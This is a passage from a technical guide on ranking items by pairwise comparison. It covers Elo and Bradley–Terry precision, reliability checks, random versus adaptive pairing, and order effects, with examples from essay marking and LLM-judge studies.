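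| Comparisons per item | Error of one rating (points) | Error of a difference (points) | Difference needed (points) | Win rate at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 155 | 304 | 85% |
| 20 | 78 | 110 | 215 | 78% |
| 50 | 49 | 69 | 136 | 69% |
| 100 | 35 | 49 | 96 | 63% |
| 400 | 17 | 25 | 48 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 16 | 30 | 54% |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. A batch fit comes close to these figures, but the error in the final ratings from an Elo run with K = 32 does not fall below the steady-state noise of 53 points.

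Errors in real studies are somewhat larger than those in the table. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, many comparisons are lopsided, and the average one carries about 70% of the information of a comparison between equally rated items. This makes errors about a fifth larger. With few comparisons, the opponents' own ratings are also uncertain, which raises the error at ten comparisons per item from 110 points to about 117.

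The formula also breaks down when data are very sparse. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that maximum-likelihood strengths can then be materially biased. Items that win or lose every comparison are also common, and they have no finite rating in a maximum-likelihood fit. An essay that beats its typical opponent 80% of the time has an 11% chance of winning all ten of its comparisons.

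*(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) advises researchers to report the gaps between neighbouring items and to treat items less than 50 points apart as practically tied. This threshold is sensible for judging whether a gap is large enough to matter, since 50 points means a win rate of only 57%. However, it works as a test of whether a gap is real only in studies with about 370 comparisons per item. With ten comparisons per item, two equal items will usually end up more than 50 points apart by chance.

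### Telling close items apart

Suppose that A beats B 51% of the time, a lead of 7 points. After $N$ direct comparisons, the observed win rate has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt N$. For a 95% interval around 51% to exclude 50%, 1.96 standard errors must be no more than 0.01, so

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 9{,}600$$

Even with this many comparisons, the observed rate will be below 51% about half the time, and the study would then miss the difference. The last column shows how many comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it.

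| True win rate | Rating lead (points) | Comparisons for the interval to exclude 50% | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 9,600 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 380 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 96 | 190 |
| 75% | 191 | 15 | 29 |

Under random pairing, A and B mostly meet other items, so each needs twice as many comparisons to measure their difference as precisely as direct pairing does. In a pool of 100 similar items, matching the precision of 9,600 direct comparisons takes 19,200 comparisons per item and 960,000 in total.

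If one language model judges the same two texts thousands of times and picks one of them 51% of the time, that figure measures only the inconsistency of that model's judgments, and most researchers would reasonably call the texts tied.

A ranking can correlate highly with the true one and still put many neighbouring items in the wrong order. If 100 items have true ratings that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, and each gets 50 comparisons with random opponents, the estimated ranking will have a correlation of about 0.96 with the true one. But neighbours near the middle of the list are only about 5 points apart, and the standard error of their estimated difference is about 77 points, so the estimate puts them in the wrong order about 47% of the time. An item in the middle is typically about 11 places from its true rank.

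Items are more spread out at the top of the list. The best item is 72 points above the runner-up on average, but its rating error is over 90 points, because most of its random opponents are too weak for the comparisons to provide much information about it.

The number of comparisons needed for a completely correct order grows very quickly with the number of items. If $n$ items are spread evenly over a fixed range, doubling $n$ halves the distance between neighbours, so each item needs four times as many comparisons. Sorting the items into a top and bottom half, or into broad tiers, takes far fewer comparisons.

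### Split-half and repeat-run checks

Researchers usually don't know the true order, but they can test whether the ranking is repeatable. In a *split-half check*, they randomly divide the data into two halves, fit ratings to each half separately, and correlate the two sets of ratings. They repeat this 100 or more times and report the median correlation so that the result doesn't depend on a single split.

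The result is too pessimistic, since each half contains only half of the comparisons. If the true ratings have variance $s^2$ and the full data leave an error variance of $v$, each half has an error variance of about $2v$. The expected correlations are

$$r_{\text{half}} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+2v}, \qquad r_{\text{full}} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+v} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

The last expression is the *Spearman–Brown formula*. If the split-half correlation is 0.60, the formula predicts that ratings from two complete studies of the same size would correlate at 0.75. The square root of that, 0.87, is the expected correlation between the study's ratings and those that unlimited comparisons would give.

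The check measures different things depending on whether the researcher splits the judges or only the comparisons. With many human judges, each judge's comparisons should stay together in one half, so that the correlation reflects disagreement between people as well as chance. With a single model as the judge, the researcher can split only the comparisons, so both halves share the model's biases and a high correlation shows only that there are enough comparisons. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, both verdicts should go in the same half.

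A *repeat run* collects a complete new set of judgements, so it needs no correction. It doubles the number of judgements, but the researcher can also change the judge or the prompt and see how much of the ranking stays the same.

*Adding volition to word processing* is a study of how useful people consider about 80,000 English words and expressions, with judgements collected in three batches. Participants saw six words at a time and chose the most and the least useful, which implies nine comparisons per set. Each batch gave six observations per word, or about 18 implied comparisons. Scores from any two batches correlated at 0.57, and the reliability of all three together was 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this value for three batches, since 3 × 0.57/(1 + 2 × 0.57) = 0.80.

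That study calculated its scores with Value Learning, an algorithm that Hollis identified, according to the study, as the best option for such data. Elo is another option. The documentation for bwsTools' *elo*, an R function for best-and-worst choices, lists a default K of 30, following a 2018 paper by Hollis. The function averages over several random orders.

### Rules of thumb from education research

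Education researchers use comparative judgement to mark essays and mathematics scripts, and have published several rules for how many comparisons to collect. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) reanalysed 101 datasets from 41 papers. Most came from education, but some concerned cold-brew coffee, cabinet posts in Brazil and images of solar eruptions.

They calculated split-half reliability for each dataset, along with a measure that needs only one fit, the *scale separation reliability*:

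$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated strengths and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The SSR is therefore the share of that variance not due to estimation error. Its median across the datasets was 0.91, while the median split-half reliability was 0.79.

Kinnear and colleagues tested whether the SSR predicts agreement between two groups of judges, using the 64 datasets whose pairs did not depend on earlier results. They calculated the SSR from half of the judges and compared it with the correlation between the two halves. When the SSR was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. They recommend an SSR of at least 0.8, instead of the customary 0.7, and at least 20 comparisons per item. In the abstract, they give ten comparisons per item because they divide the total number of comparisons by the number of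 items, and each comparison involves two items.

Earlier recommendations ranged from 10 to 41 comparisons per item. A 2019 analysis of 49 education datasets by Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 and a reliability of 0.90 took 26 to 37. The precision formula explains why no single number works. Combining it with $r_{\text{full}}$, and allowing for lopsided contests, gives these approximate requirements under random pairing and a batch fit:

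| Standard deviation of true ratings (points) | Comparisons per item for reliability 0.70 | For 0.80 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | 200 | 450 |
| 100 | 32 | 55 | 120 |
| 200 | 11 | 18 | 40 |

The published thresholds are close to the last row. They suit school essays, which differ widely in quality, but 20 comparisons per item would be far too few for similar research ideas or for answers from closely matched models.

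Reliability also depends on the material being compared. The number of comparisons per item explained only about 28% of the variation in reliability. In three datasets on coffee, ice cream and pizza, the SSR was below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. Tastes in food differ, so the people sampled may have had no strongly shared ranking for more data to reveal.

### Larger sets and simulated budgets

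The precision formula does not contain the number of items, but experiments suggest that larger sets need somewhat more comparisons per item. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) studied how to label items as above or below average. In its simulations, the total number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of items. At that rate, going from 100 items to 10,000 doubles the comparisons needed per item.

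They also asked paid workers which of two Twitter conversations about climate change showed more disagreement. Two workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs of 41 conversations. When they recalculated the labels from random subsets of these 1,640 judgements and compared them with the labels from the full set, the same growth rule fitted. But the full set contained the subsets, so agreement had to approach 100% as the subsets grew, whether or not the full set's labels were accurate. The growth rule has not been proved mathematically, and it applies to labels with two values, which are much easier to get right than a complete order.

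A better benchmark is independent of the data under test, or at least much larger. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) compares rankings built from 10 to 1,000 comparisons per pair with a reference ranking built from 100,000 per pair, counts the changes in rank, and averages the counts over 100 trials. It also adopts a number of comparisons that grows as $n \log n$. Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when many comparisons ended in draws, because the items became hard to distinguish and many more observations were needed for a stable order.

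In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) simulated rating texts for bias with different comparison budgets. Each set had 1,000 texts with true scores from 1 to 1,000. The simulated judge chose correctly 80% of the time when two texts' true scores were 90 points apart, and in some runs it also consistently misplaced 50 or 200 of the texts. All texts started at a rating of 1500, with K = 32.

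| Method | Cost in model calls | Rank correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 0.92 |
| The same, but dropping the highest and lowest texts after round 8 | 4,759 | 0.89 |
| Three rounds of ranking ten texts at a time | 1,500 | 0.93 |

The first row has 24 comparisons per text and the second has about 9.5 on average, so using 60% fewer comparisons lowered the correlation only slightly. The task was easy, though, because two texts drawn at random from an even spread of scores are 333 points apart on average, and at that distance the simulated judge is right about 97% of the time. In the third row, each list of ten implies 45 comparisons. Haak and Schaer counted each list as five calls because it is longer to read. Lists did worse than pairs for the same number of implied comparisons, perhaps because comparisons from one list are not independent, but they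 used far fewer calls.

Ranking had little or no advantage over asking for a score directly on real texts. On Reddit posts that crowd workers had labelled for hostility towards social groups, GPT-5-mini's direct scores had a correlation of 0.542 with the labels, and scores from a Bradley–Terry fit to its ranked lists had a correlation of 0.537.

### Halving the judges: the strength of 82 men

In *Why rate when you could compare?*, Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018) had 56 students in a laboratory rate how strong the men in 82 photographs looked, on a seven-point scale. Each student also chose the stronger-looking man in 82 pairs, which gave 4,592 comparisons, or 112 per photograph. Clark and colleagues used K = 100 and an initial rating of 0, and averaged the Elo ratings over 100 random orders. They then repeated the calculations with half of the students and with a quarter. The table gives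 correlations with the men's measured grip strength and body size.

| Students | Comparisons per photograph | Grip: Elo | Grip: seven-point ratings | Body size: Elo | Body size: seven-point ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 112 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 28 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Comparisons from half of the students did as well as ratings from all of them, so Clark and colleagues suggest that comparisons need only half as many participants. They base this on differences of a few hundredths in a sample of 82 men. Each student also saw every photograph twice in the comparisons but only once in the ratings. The comparisons were quicker, however, at 0.64 seconds per decision, compared with 1.0 for ratings.

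The study also had another 96 people do the same tasks online, and their averaged Elo ratings correlated at 0.97 with those from the laboratory. The ranking was therefore highly repeatable, but its correlation with grip strength was only 0.44 in the laboratory and 0.43 online. More judges could hardly have improved the correlation with grip strength, because it depends on how well people can see strength in a photograph and how well grip represents it.

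Elo ratings from a single pass through the comparisons were much less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two groups. At K = 100, the steady-state noise is about 93 points, and a final rating holds only as much information as 14 equally weighted comparisons. Most of the information in the 112 comparisons was therefore lost until the averaging recovered it.

To measure how consistent judges are, Clark and colleagues proposed an index that counts upsets:

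$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is 1 if the lower-rated item won comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ leaves out comparisons between equally rated items. Random choices give an index of about 0.5. A weighted version counts an upset more heavily when the rating difference is larger. For the laboratory data, the plain index was 0.766 and the weighted index was 0.864.

The manual for the accompanying software, *Preference Rating for Visual Stimuli Based on Elo Ratings* (Neumann, 2019), describes a function that recalculates the weighted index each time a judge is added. The index levelled off after roughly 30 judges in the laboratory and 40 online, or about 60 and 80 comparisons per photograph. Clark and colleagues suggest that these could be the smallest numbers of judges needed for a relatively stable ranking.

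A plateau in the stability index is weak evidence that the ranking has settled. In the Bradley–Terry model, upsets happen between close items even when the ratings are perfect, so the index levels off at a value that depends on how different the items are. At that point the researcher knows the upset rate, but the order of neighbouring items may still be unsettled. If all 82 men looked equally strong, the index would quickly level off near 0.5, and the ranking would be random.

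### Ranking 11,513 conference papers

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested whether more comparisons bring a ranking closer to human opinion. They ranked papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and compared the rankings with the papers' average scores from human reviewers. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which read only titles and abstracts.

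Huang and Zhou first tested five methods on 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of scores. In three of the methods, the model scored each paper alone, alongside three similar papers with known scores, or in a group of five. The other two compared papers in pairs, using either Elo ratings or a Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records. The Elo runs used K = 32 and random pairs fixed in advance. They then repeated direct scoring, Elo and the Swiss tournament on all 11,513 submissions with scores.

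| Papers | Method | Model calls per paper | Rank correlation with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | Direct score, one run | 1 | 0.422 |
| 232 | Direct score, average of five runs | 5 | 0.482 |
| 232 | Elo, 10 comparisons per paper | 5 | 0.410 |
| 11,513 | Direct score, average of three runs | 3 | 0.204 |
| 11,513 | Elo, 15 comparisons per paper | 7.5 | 0.132 |
| 11,513 | Elo, 25 comparisons per paper | 12.5 | 0.142 |

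Direct scores agreed with the reviewers as well as Elo ratings did at a fifth of the cost, and better at equal cost. Correlations were lower on the full set because most papers there had middling scores, which are hard to order. Huang and Zhou estimate that disagreement among reviewers also limits any method to a correlation of about 0.95 on the 232 papers and 0.82 on the full set, far above what the model reached.

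Raising the number of comparisons per paper from 15 to 25 added 57,565 comparisons but increased the correlation by only 0.01. The two Elo rankings agreed at 0.811, but this doesn't measure agreement between independent runs, because the larger run contains all the comparisons of the smaller one. If the added comparisons came last, even a judge that chose at random would have produced an agreement of about 0.55.

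Under the approximations for constant K, an agreement of 0.811 fits true ratings with a standard deviation of about 100 points. In a true repeat, two independent runs of 25 comparisons per paper would then agree at only about 0.65. On the same assumptions, unlimited comparisons would raise the correlation with reviewers from 0.142 to about 0.18, still below the 0.204 from direct scores. The ranking was noisy, but the judge accounted for most of its disagreement with the reviewers.

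Changing the judge and the prompts had a much larger effect than changing the number of comparisons. With Llama 3.3-70B or GPT-oss-120B in place of GPT-4o-mini, and shorter prompts, Elo's correlation on the 232 papers fell from 0.410 to about 0.04.

Direct scoring was better than Elo at deciding which papers to reject on the full set when Huang and Zhou chose a cut-off for each method that rejected the right share of papers. Its agreement beyond chance was 0.112, against 0.079 for Elo. Elo seemed better with a fixed cut-off of 6 out of 10, where it identified 66.4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while direct scoring identified 4.3%. When scoring directly, the model gave almost every paper a 6 or more, whereas Huang and Zhou had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10, which moved many papers below the cut-off.

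The choice of benchmark can also change which method looks best. Huang and Zhou compared the ratings of 126 of the papers with later citations. The correlation was 0.308 for Elo, 0.238 for direct scoring and 0.568 for the human reviewers' scores.

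## Should pairs be drawn at random?

In most studies, pairs should be drawn at random, as long as every item ends up with about the same number of comparisons. Random pairs link all the items quickly, and they give the ratings a clear meaning even when the judge's choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. The main alternative, pairing items with similar ratings, can require fewer comparisons when the items differ widely, but it can also distort the ratings and make them look more reliable than they are.

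### What random pairing gives

Suppose a researcher draws 5,000 pairs at random from 200 essays. Each draw includes a given essay with probability 2/200, or 1%, so the number of comparisons per essay follows a binomial distribution:

$$\text{mean} = 5{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{5{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 7.0$$

About 95% of the essays get between 36 and 64 comparisons. The least-compared essay typically gets about 32 and the most-compared about 70. The precision formula in the previous section gives rating errors of about 61 and 41 points for these two essays, against 49 for an essay with exactly 50 comparisons.

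There are 19,900 possible pairs. The 5,000 draws cover about 4,420 of them, and about 530 pairs come up more than once. Repeats are useful only if the judge's verdict on the same pair can vary. Otherwise, about 12% of the draws add no information.

A path of comparisons must also lead from any item to any other. Otherwise the set falls into separate pools with no common scale. After 500 random comparisons, an average of 1.3 of the 200 essays still have not been compared. After 1,000, the chance that any essay is left out is under 1%, and a random set of pairs that leaves no item out is nearly always connected. A batch fit also requires that, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, an item from each group has beaten an item from the other. Otherwise the estimated gap between the groups is infinite.

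### Why a chain of comparisons is not enough

A connected set of comparisons can still measure some gaps poorly. Suppose the judge compares each of the same 200 essays only with its neighbours in a chain. The 5,000 comparisons then give each of the 199 neighbouring pairs about 25. If the essays are of similar quality, a batch fit measures the gap between two neighbours with an error of about 69 points, the same as for any two essays under random pairing. But the gap between the two ends of the chain is the sum of 199 such gaps, so its error is 69 × √199, or about 980 points.

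The *spectral gap*, which appeared earlier in the limits on Elo's long-run error, measures this difference between a chain and a well-mixed set of pairs. If $q_{ij}$ is the probability that a comparison is between items $i$ and $j$, the spectral gap is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with $-q_{ij}$ off the diagonal and each item's total probability of taking part on the diagonal. When the items are similar, it determines how fast the most persistent pattern of errors in their Elo ratings fades. On a chain, that pattern is a gentle slope, with ratings too high at one end and too low at the other, and each comparison of neighbours reveals only a tiny part of it.

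For $n$ items, the spectral gap is $2/(n-1)$ under random pairing and about $\pi^2/n^3$ on a chain. With 200 items, the gap is about 8,100 times smaller on the chain. At K = 32, random pairing reduces an error to 37% of its size in about 22 comparisons per item, while the chain needs about 176,000 per item to reduce its slowest-shrinking pattern of errors by the same proportion.

Researchers can't always compare every pair. A judge might be able to compare only essays on the same topic, with a few exceptions. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti studied how often to use each permitted pair to make the spectral gap as large as possible. In their main example, the items form two equal groups, with all pairs permitted within each group but only $k$ between them. If all permitted pairs are used equally often, the number of comparisons needed for $n$ items grows like $n^3/k$, ignoring logarithmic factors.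 With the best probabilities for choosing pairs, it grows only like $n$, because pairs between the groups are used much more often.

For example, if every pair within two groups of 20 items is permitted but only one pair between the groups, there are 381 permitted pairs. If all were used equally often, 5,000 comparisons would include the pair linking the groups only about 13 times, leaving an error of about 100 points in the estimated gap between the groups. In simulations of this arrangement, choosing pairs with Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's probabilities reduced the error in the ratings much faster than using all pairs equally. Standard optimisation software can find the best probabilities for any set of permitted pairs.

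Changing how often each pair is drawn does little for a chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours. Even the best probabilities raise the spectral gap by only about 22%. Adding a few comparisons between distant items helps far more.

### When the order depends on the pairs

The choice of pairs affects the precision of the ratings and, unless the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, can also affect the values they converge to. Tang and colleagues proved that with random pairing and unlimited data, the best-fitting ratings rank the items by average win rate. Elo ratings converge to these best-fitting ratings if K shrinks at a suitable rate.

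The proof is short. At the best fit, each item's forecasts match its results on average, so for every item $i$

$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,(P_{ij} - E_{ij}) = 0$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the judge's true probability of preferring $i$ to $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the forecast from the fitted ratings. If the researcher draws the two items independently, $q_{ij}$ is the product of $q_i$ and $q_j$, and $q_i$ cancels out:

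$$\sum_j q_j P_{ij} = \sum_j q_j E_{ij}$$

The left side is item $i$'s average win rate. The right side depends only on $i$'s rating and rises with it, so an item with a higher win rate must have a higher rating. This holds even if the researcher draws some items more often than others, as long as the choice of one item does not influence the choice of its opponent. As an earlier section showed, ranking items by win rate gives the correct order whenever the judge's preferences are strongly transitive.

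If pairs are not drawn independently, the fitted order can be wrong even with unlimited data. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five items whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The preferences are strongly transitive, and item 2 has a 60% chance of beating item 3. The comparisons use only the pairs 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5, in equal numbers. The table gives the fitted ratings in points above item 5, next to the win rates that random pairing would produce.

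| Item | Rating from the four pairs | Average win rate against all others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 952 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 155 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 799 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.13 |

Item 3 is rated 644 points above item 2, so the ratings predict that it wins 98% of their meetings, when the correct figure is 40%. Item 3 is rated this high because it beats item 5 in 99% of their meetings. Item 2 would do equally well against item 5 but never meets it, so the model's estimate of that result depends on how both items do against item 4. Item 2 beats item 4 70% of the time and item 4 beats item 5 51% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives item 2 only a 71% chance against item 5.

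Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 comparisons from this example and calculated 90% intervals for the ratings by resampling. The interval for item 3 ran from about 726 to 813 points and that for item 2 from about 125 to 203. Such intervals are the usual measure of uncertainty, and here they were far apart even though the order was wrong.

The example is artificial, but uneven pairing is common. In seven of the eight datasets that Tang and colleagues examined, stronger items tended to meet stronger opponents. The correlation between the ratings of the two sides was 0.40 for chess, 0.57 for Scrabble and 0.37 for language models on Chatbot Arena.

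### The case for pairing similar items

A comparison between equally rated items gives the most information, about three times as much as one between items 400 points apart. How much avoiding lopsided pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed depends on how widely the true ratings are spread. The table is calculated for true ratings that follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of true ratings (points) | Information from a random pair, relative to an even pair | Largest possible saving in comparisons |
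|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 13% |
| 200 | 68% | 32% |
| 400 | 43% | 57% |

These savings are upper limits, because a researcher who already knew which items were equally good would not need the study. The benefit is greatest at the top and bottom of the list. In the previous section's example of 100 items, the best item's rating had an error of over 90 points, which would fall to about 49 if its opponents were equally strong.

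Pairing items too strictly by rating brings back the problem of the chain. If items are sorted by rating and each meets only opponents within 10% of the list on either side, the most persistent errors fade roughly 60 times more slowly than under random pairing, by the approximation for similar items. Current ratings are noisy, particularly at first, so items actually meet a wider range of opponents and the slowdown is smaller.

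### Swiss tournaments

Most recent studies that pair similar items borrow the Swiss system from chess. Players meet over a fixed number of rounds without elimination, and each round pairs players with roughly equal scores (Csató and Sziklai, 2026, *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*). Csató and Sziklai's simulations of chess team tournaments confirmed that extra rounds make the final ranking more accurate. They also cite a result that when eight players play three rounds and the stronger player always wins, the tournament ranks the first and last players correctly, but not those in the middle.

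Such a tournament gives players opponents of unequal strength by design, so a player's score depends on whom it faced. In Huang and Zhou's study, a Swiss tournament on conference papers did poorly because each paper was scored by its win record alone. A batch fit corrects for the strength of the opponents, and the three studies below all use one.

In their study of counselling skills, Chen and colleagues ran a four-round Swiss tournament among 12 language models, which covered at most 24 of the 66 possible pairs. To check the method, they ran both a Swiss tournament and a full round-robin with six of the models. The final scores did not differ significantly, although the Swiss tournament used 600 comparisons per model instead of 1,000. They did not test random pairs with the same number of comparisons, which would probably have come close to the round-robin as well.

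*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) compared a ranking based on selected pairs with one based on all pairs. The paper presents a test of search engines for mathematics, with 1,000 given problems and 150 candidates for each. A language model judges which of two candidates is more relevant to the given problem. The first round pairs candidates at random, and each later round pairs candidates that have similar numbers of wins and have not yet been compared. Twenty rounds take 1,500 comparisons per given problem, instead of the 11,175 needed for all pairs. The resulting ranking disagreed with the ranking from all pairs on about 700 pairs, or 6%.

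They then compared the rankings with human judgements on 200 examples.

| Pairing | Comparisons per given problem | Agreement with human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 11,175 | 79.0% |
| Swiss, 20 rounds | 1,500 | 78.0% |
| Random, same budget | 1,500 | 75.6% |

The Swiss tournament beat random pairing by 2.4 percentage points, or about five examples out of 200, which is too small a difference to settle the question. All three figures are also close to the 75% agreement between the two human annotators on the 20 examples they both judged, so the human judgements were probably too noisy to separate the methods well.

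### How adaptive pairing distorted a ranking of jokes

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine language models write jokes for the same headlines. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the nine, was the main judge, and an outside model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged the same pairs again. Their pairing scheme favours models with similar provisional scores and pairs that have met less often. They use the provisional scores only to choose pairs, and they calculate the final ratings with a batch fit.

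One pairing scheme favours pairs of models with similar provisional scores and pairs that have met less often. It uses the provisional scores only to choose pairs, and a batch fit calculates the final ratings.

Ajayi and Mitra tested the scheme on 300 headlines. Comparing all 36 pairs of models on each headline took 10,800 judgements. Smaller versions used 12 or 8 pairs per headline. GPT-5 stayed first, and the bottom two models kept their places in every version, but the order in the middle changed. The table compares the full set with the 8-pair version for five of the models.

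| Model | Rating, all pairs | Rating, 8 pairs | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, 8 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1157 | 1044 | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1115 | 1190 | 62.6% | 45.3% |
| HumorGen-7B | 1093 | 950 | 59.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 1015 | 1122 | 49.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 761 | 831 | 21.8% | 42.3% |

A batch fit is necessary because win rates alone would have ranked Llama above GPT OSS in the 8-pair version, although Llama is far weaker. The fit corrected that mistake but introduced others, moving GPT OSS up from sixth place to third and HumorGen down from fourth to sixth.

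Chance is unlikely to explain these changes. The ratings in the table moved by 70 to 143 points, but the 8-pair version still gave each model about 530 comparisons, and with random pairs the errors would have been around 20 points. For six of the nine models, the rating from all pairs also lies outside the 95% interval that Ajayi and Mitra calculated for the 8-pair rating. The most likely cause, as in Tang and colleagues' example, is that the judge's choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the ratings depend on which models were compared with each other.

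A second judge did not reveal the problem, because it judged the same pairs and so reproduced the same distortion. On another set of 400 prompts, two judges produced exactly the same order in the 8-pair version, but slightly different orders when they judged all pairs. HumorGen came sixth under both judges in the 8-pair version, down from third under one and fourth under the other when they judged all pairs.

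Ajayi and Mitra recommend the 12-pair version when a full comparison is impractical. It kept the order closer to the full one, but for five of the nine models the rating from all pairs still fell outside the interval, though only just for one of them. They also simulated pools of up to 100,000 items and recovered the true order well, but the simulations assumed that the Bradley–Terry model holds, so they could not show this kind of distortion.

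### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Education researchers call a scheme *adaptive comparative judgement* when it uses earlier results to choose later pairs. Such schemes can make a ranking look reliable even when the judge is guessing. Suppose a set of essays are all equally good and every verdict is a coin toss. Some essays win more than half of their comparisons by luck, and the scheme then pairs them with other lucky essays. A batch fit gives the winners of these later comparisons extra credit because their opponents appear strong.

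For similar items, the linear approximation from the section on K makes this precise. Measure ratings from the average of the pool, and suppose an essay's opponents have an average rating of $\rho$ times its own. If the essay's win rate is $w$, its fitted rating is

$$R = \frac{695\,(w - \tfrac12)}{1-\rho}$$

Random pairing makes $\rho$ about zero. At $\rho = 0.5$, every rating is twice as far from the average as luck alone would put it. The usual standard errors hardly change, because they depend mainly on the number of comparisons. The scale separation reliability from the previous section then becomes

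$$\text{SSR} = 1 - (1-\rho)^2$$

This is 0.75 at $\rho = 0.5$, although the true reliability is zero. Kinnear and colleagues excluded adaptive datasets when they tested whether this measure predicts agreement between judges, so their recommended threshold of 0.8 does not apply to adaptive studies.

A sound way to check the ratings is to run the whole tournament twice, with new judgements and newly chosen pairs, and correlate the two sets of ratings. Splitting the comparisons from one tournament into halves is not enough, because the results in both halves helped to choose the pairs.

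Early errors also waste some comparisons. If a strong essay loses its first two comparisons by chance, a Swiss scheme pairs it with weak essays next, and beating them reveals little about how strong it is. A batch fit accounts for the weak opponents but cannot recover the information that stronger ones would have provided.

### Equal counts with random pairs

A balanced random design avoids the uneven comparison counts of random pairing without using any results. The researcher shuffles the items, pairs them off in the shuffled order, and repeats this for as many rounds as the budget allows. With 200 essays, 50 rounds of 100 pairs give every essay 50 comparisons. Three rounds, or 300 comparisons, are nearly always enough to connect all the essays, while fully random draws need about 1,000.

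At 50 comparisons per essay, balancing the number of comparisons lowers the average squared error by only about 2%, but it cuts the error of the least-compared essay from 61 points to 49. Balancing matters more in small studies. With 1,000 random comparisons among the 200 essays, the average essay gets 10, but the least-compared essay gets only two or three. Its error is then 200 points or more, compared with 110 for an essay with 10 comparisons.

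Independent shuffles still repeat some pairs. A round-robin timetable, like those used by sports leagues, avoids this because it includes each pair once. For 200 essays, it has 199 rounds. Assigning the essays to the timetable at random and then picking 50 rounds at random gives every essay the same number of comparisons, with no repeated pairs. Fifty consecutive rounds would mix the essays less well, because their pairs follow a regular pattern in the standard timetable. Each essay should also appear first in about half of its comparisons, so that position bias affects all essays equally.

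If the items are likely to differ widely, a researcher can run several balanced rounds first, then pair items by rating, and fit all the comparisons together. The balanced rounds keep distant items linked. A fit to those rounds alone should also give about the same ratings as the full fit, within its larger errors. If the two sets of ratings differ by much more than that, pairing by rating has probably distorted the scale, and the ratings from the balanced rounds are safer.

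## Does the order of comparisons matter, and is it better to fit them all at once?

The order of comparisons affects Elo ratings because later results count for more than earlier ones. Fitting all the comparisons at once gives the same ratings in any order. For items that do not change, this is almost always the better choice because it gives every comparison equal weight.

Suppose essays A, B and C all start at 1000 and K = 32. The judge prefers A to B, then B to C, then C to A.

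| After | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 |
| A beats B | 1016.0 | 984.0 | 1000.0 |
| B beats C | 1016.0 | 1000.7 | 983.3 |
| C beats A | 998.5 | 1000.7 | 1000.8 |

Each essay has one win and one loss, yet C finishes first and A last. If the comparisons had started with B's win over C and ended with A's win over B, B would have finished last.

Gaps of 2 points are harmless, but longer runs of results can produce larger gaps. Suppose an essay starts at 1000, with K = 32, and wins five of its ten comparisons against opponents whose ratings stay at 1000. It finishes at 985 if the five wins come first and at 1015 if the five losses come first.

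### How much noise the order adds

A comparison followed by $j$ others for the same item has a weight of about $K(1-K/695)^j$ in the final rating. Shuffling the comparisons hands these unequal weights to different results, and this produces the *order noise*. The results themselves also contain luck, which would change only if the judge made new comparisons. This is the *sampling error*. For similar items, the approximations from the section on K give the variance of each after $m$ comparisons per item:

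$$\text{sampling} = \frac{120{,}700}{m}\left(1-e^{-x}\right)^2, \qquad \text{order} = 86.9K\left(1-e^{-2x}\right) - \text{sampling}, \qquad x = \frac{mK}{695}$$

The table gives the standard deviations at K = 32.

| Comparisons per item | Order noise (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 47 |
| 50 | 28 | 44 |
| 200 | 47 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 11 |

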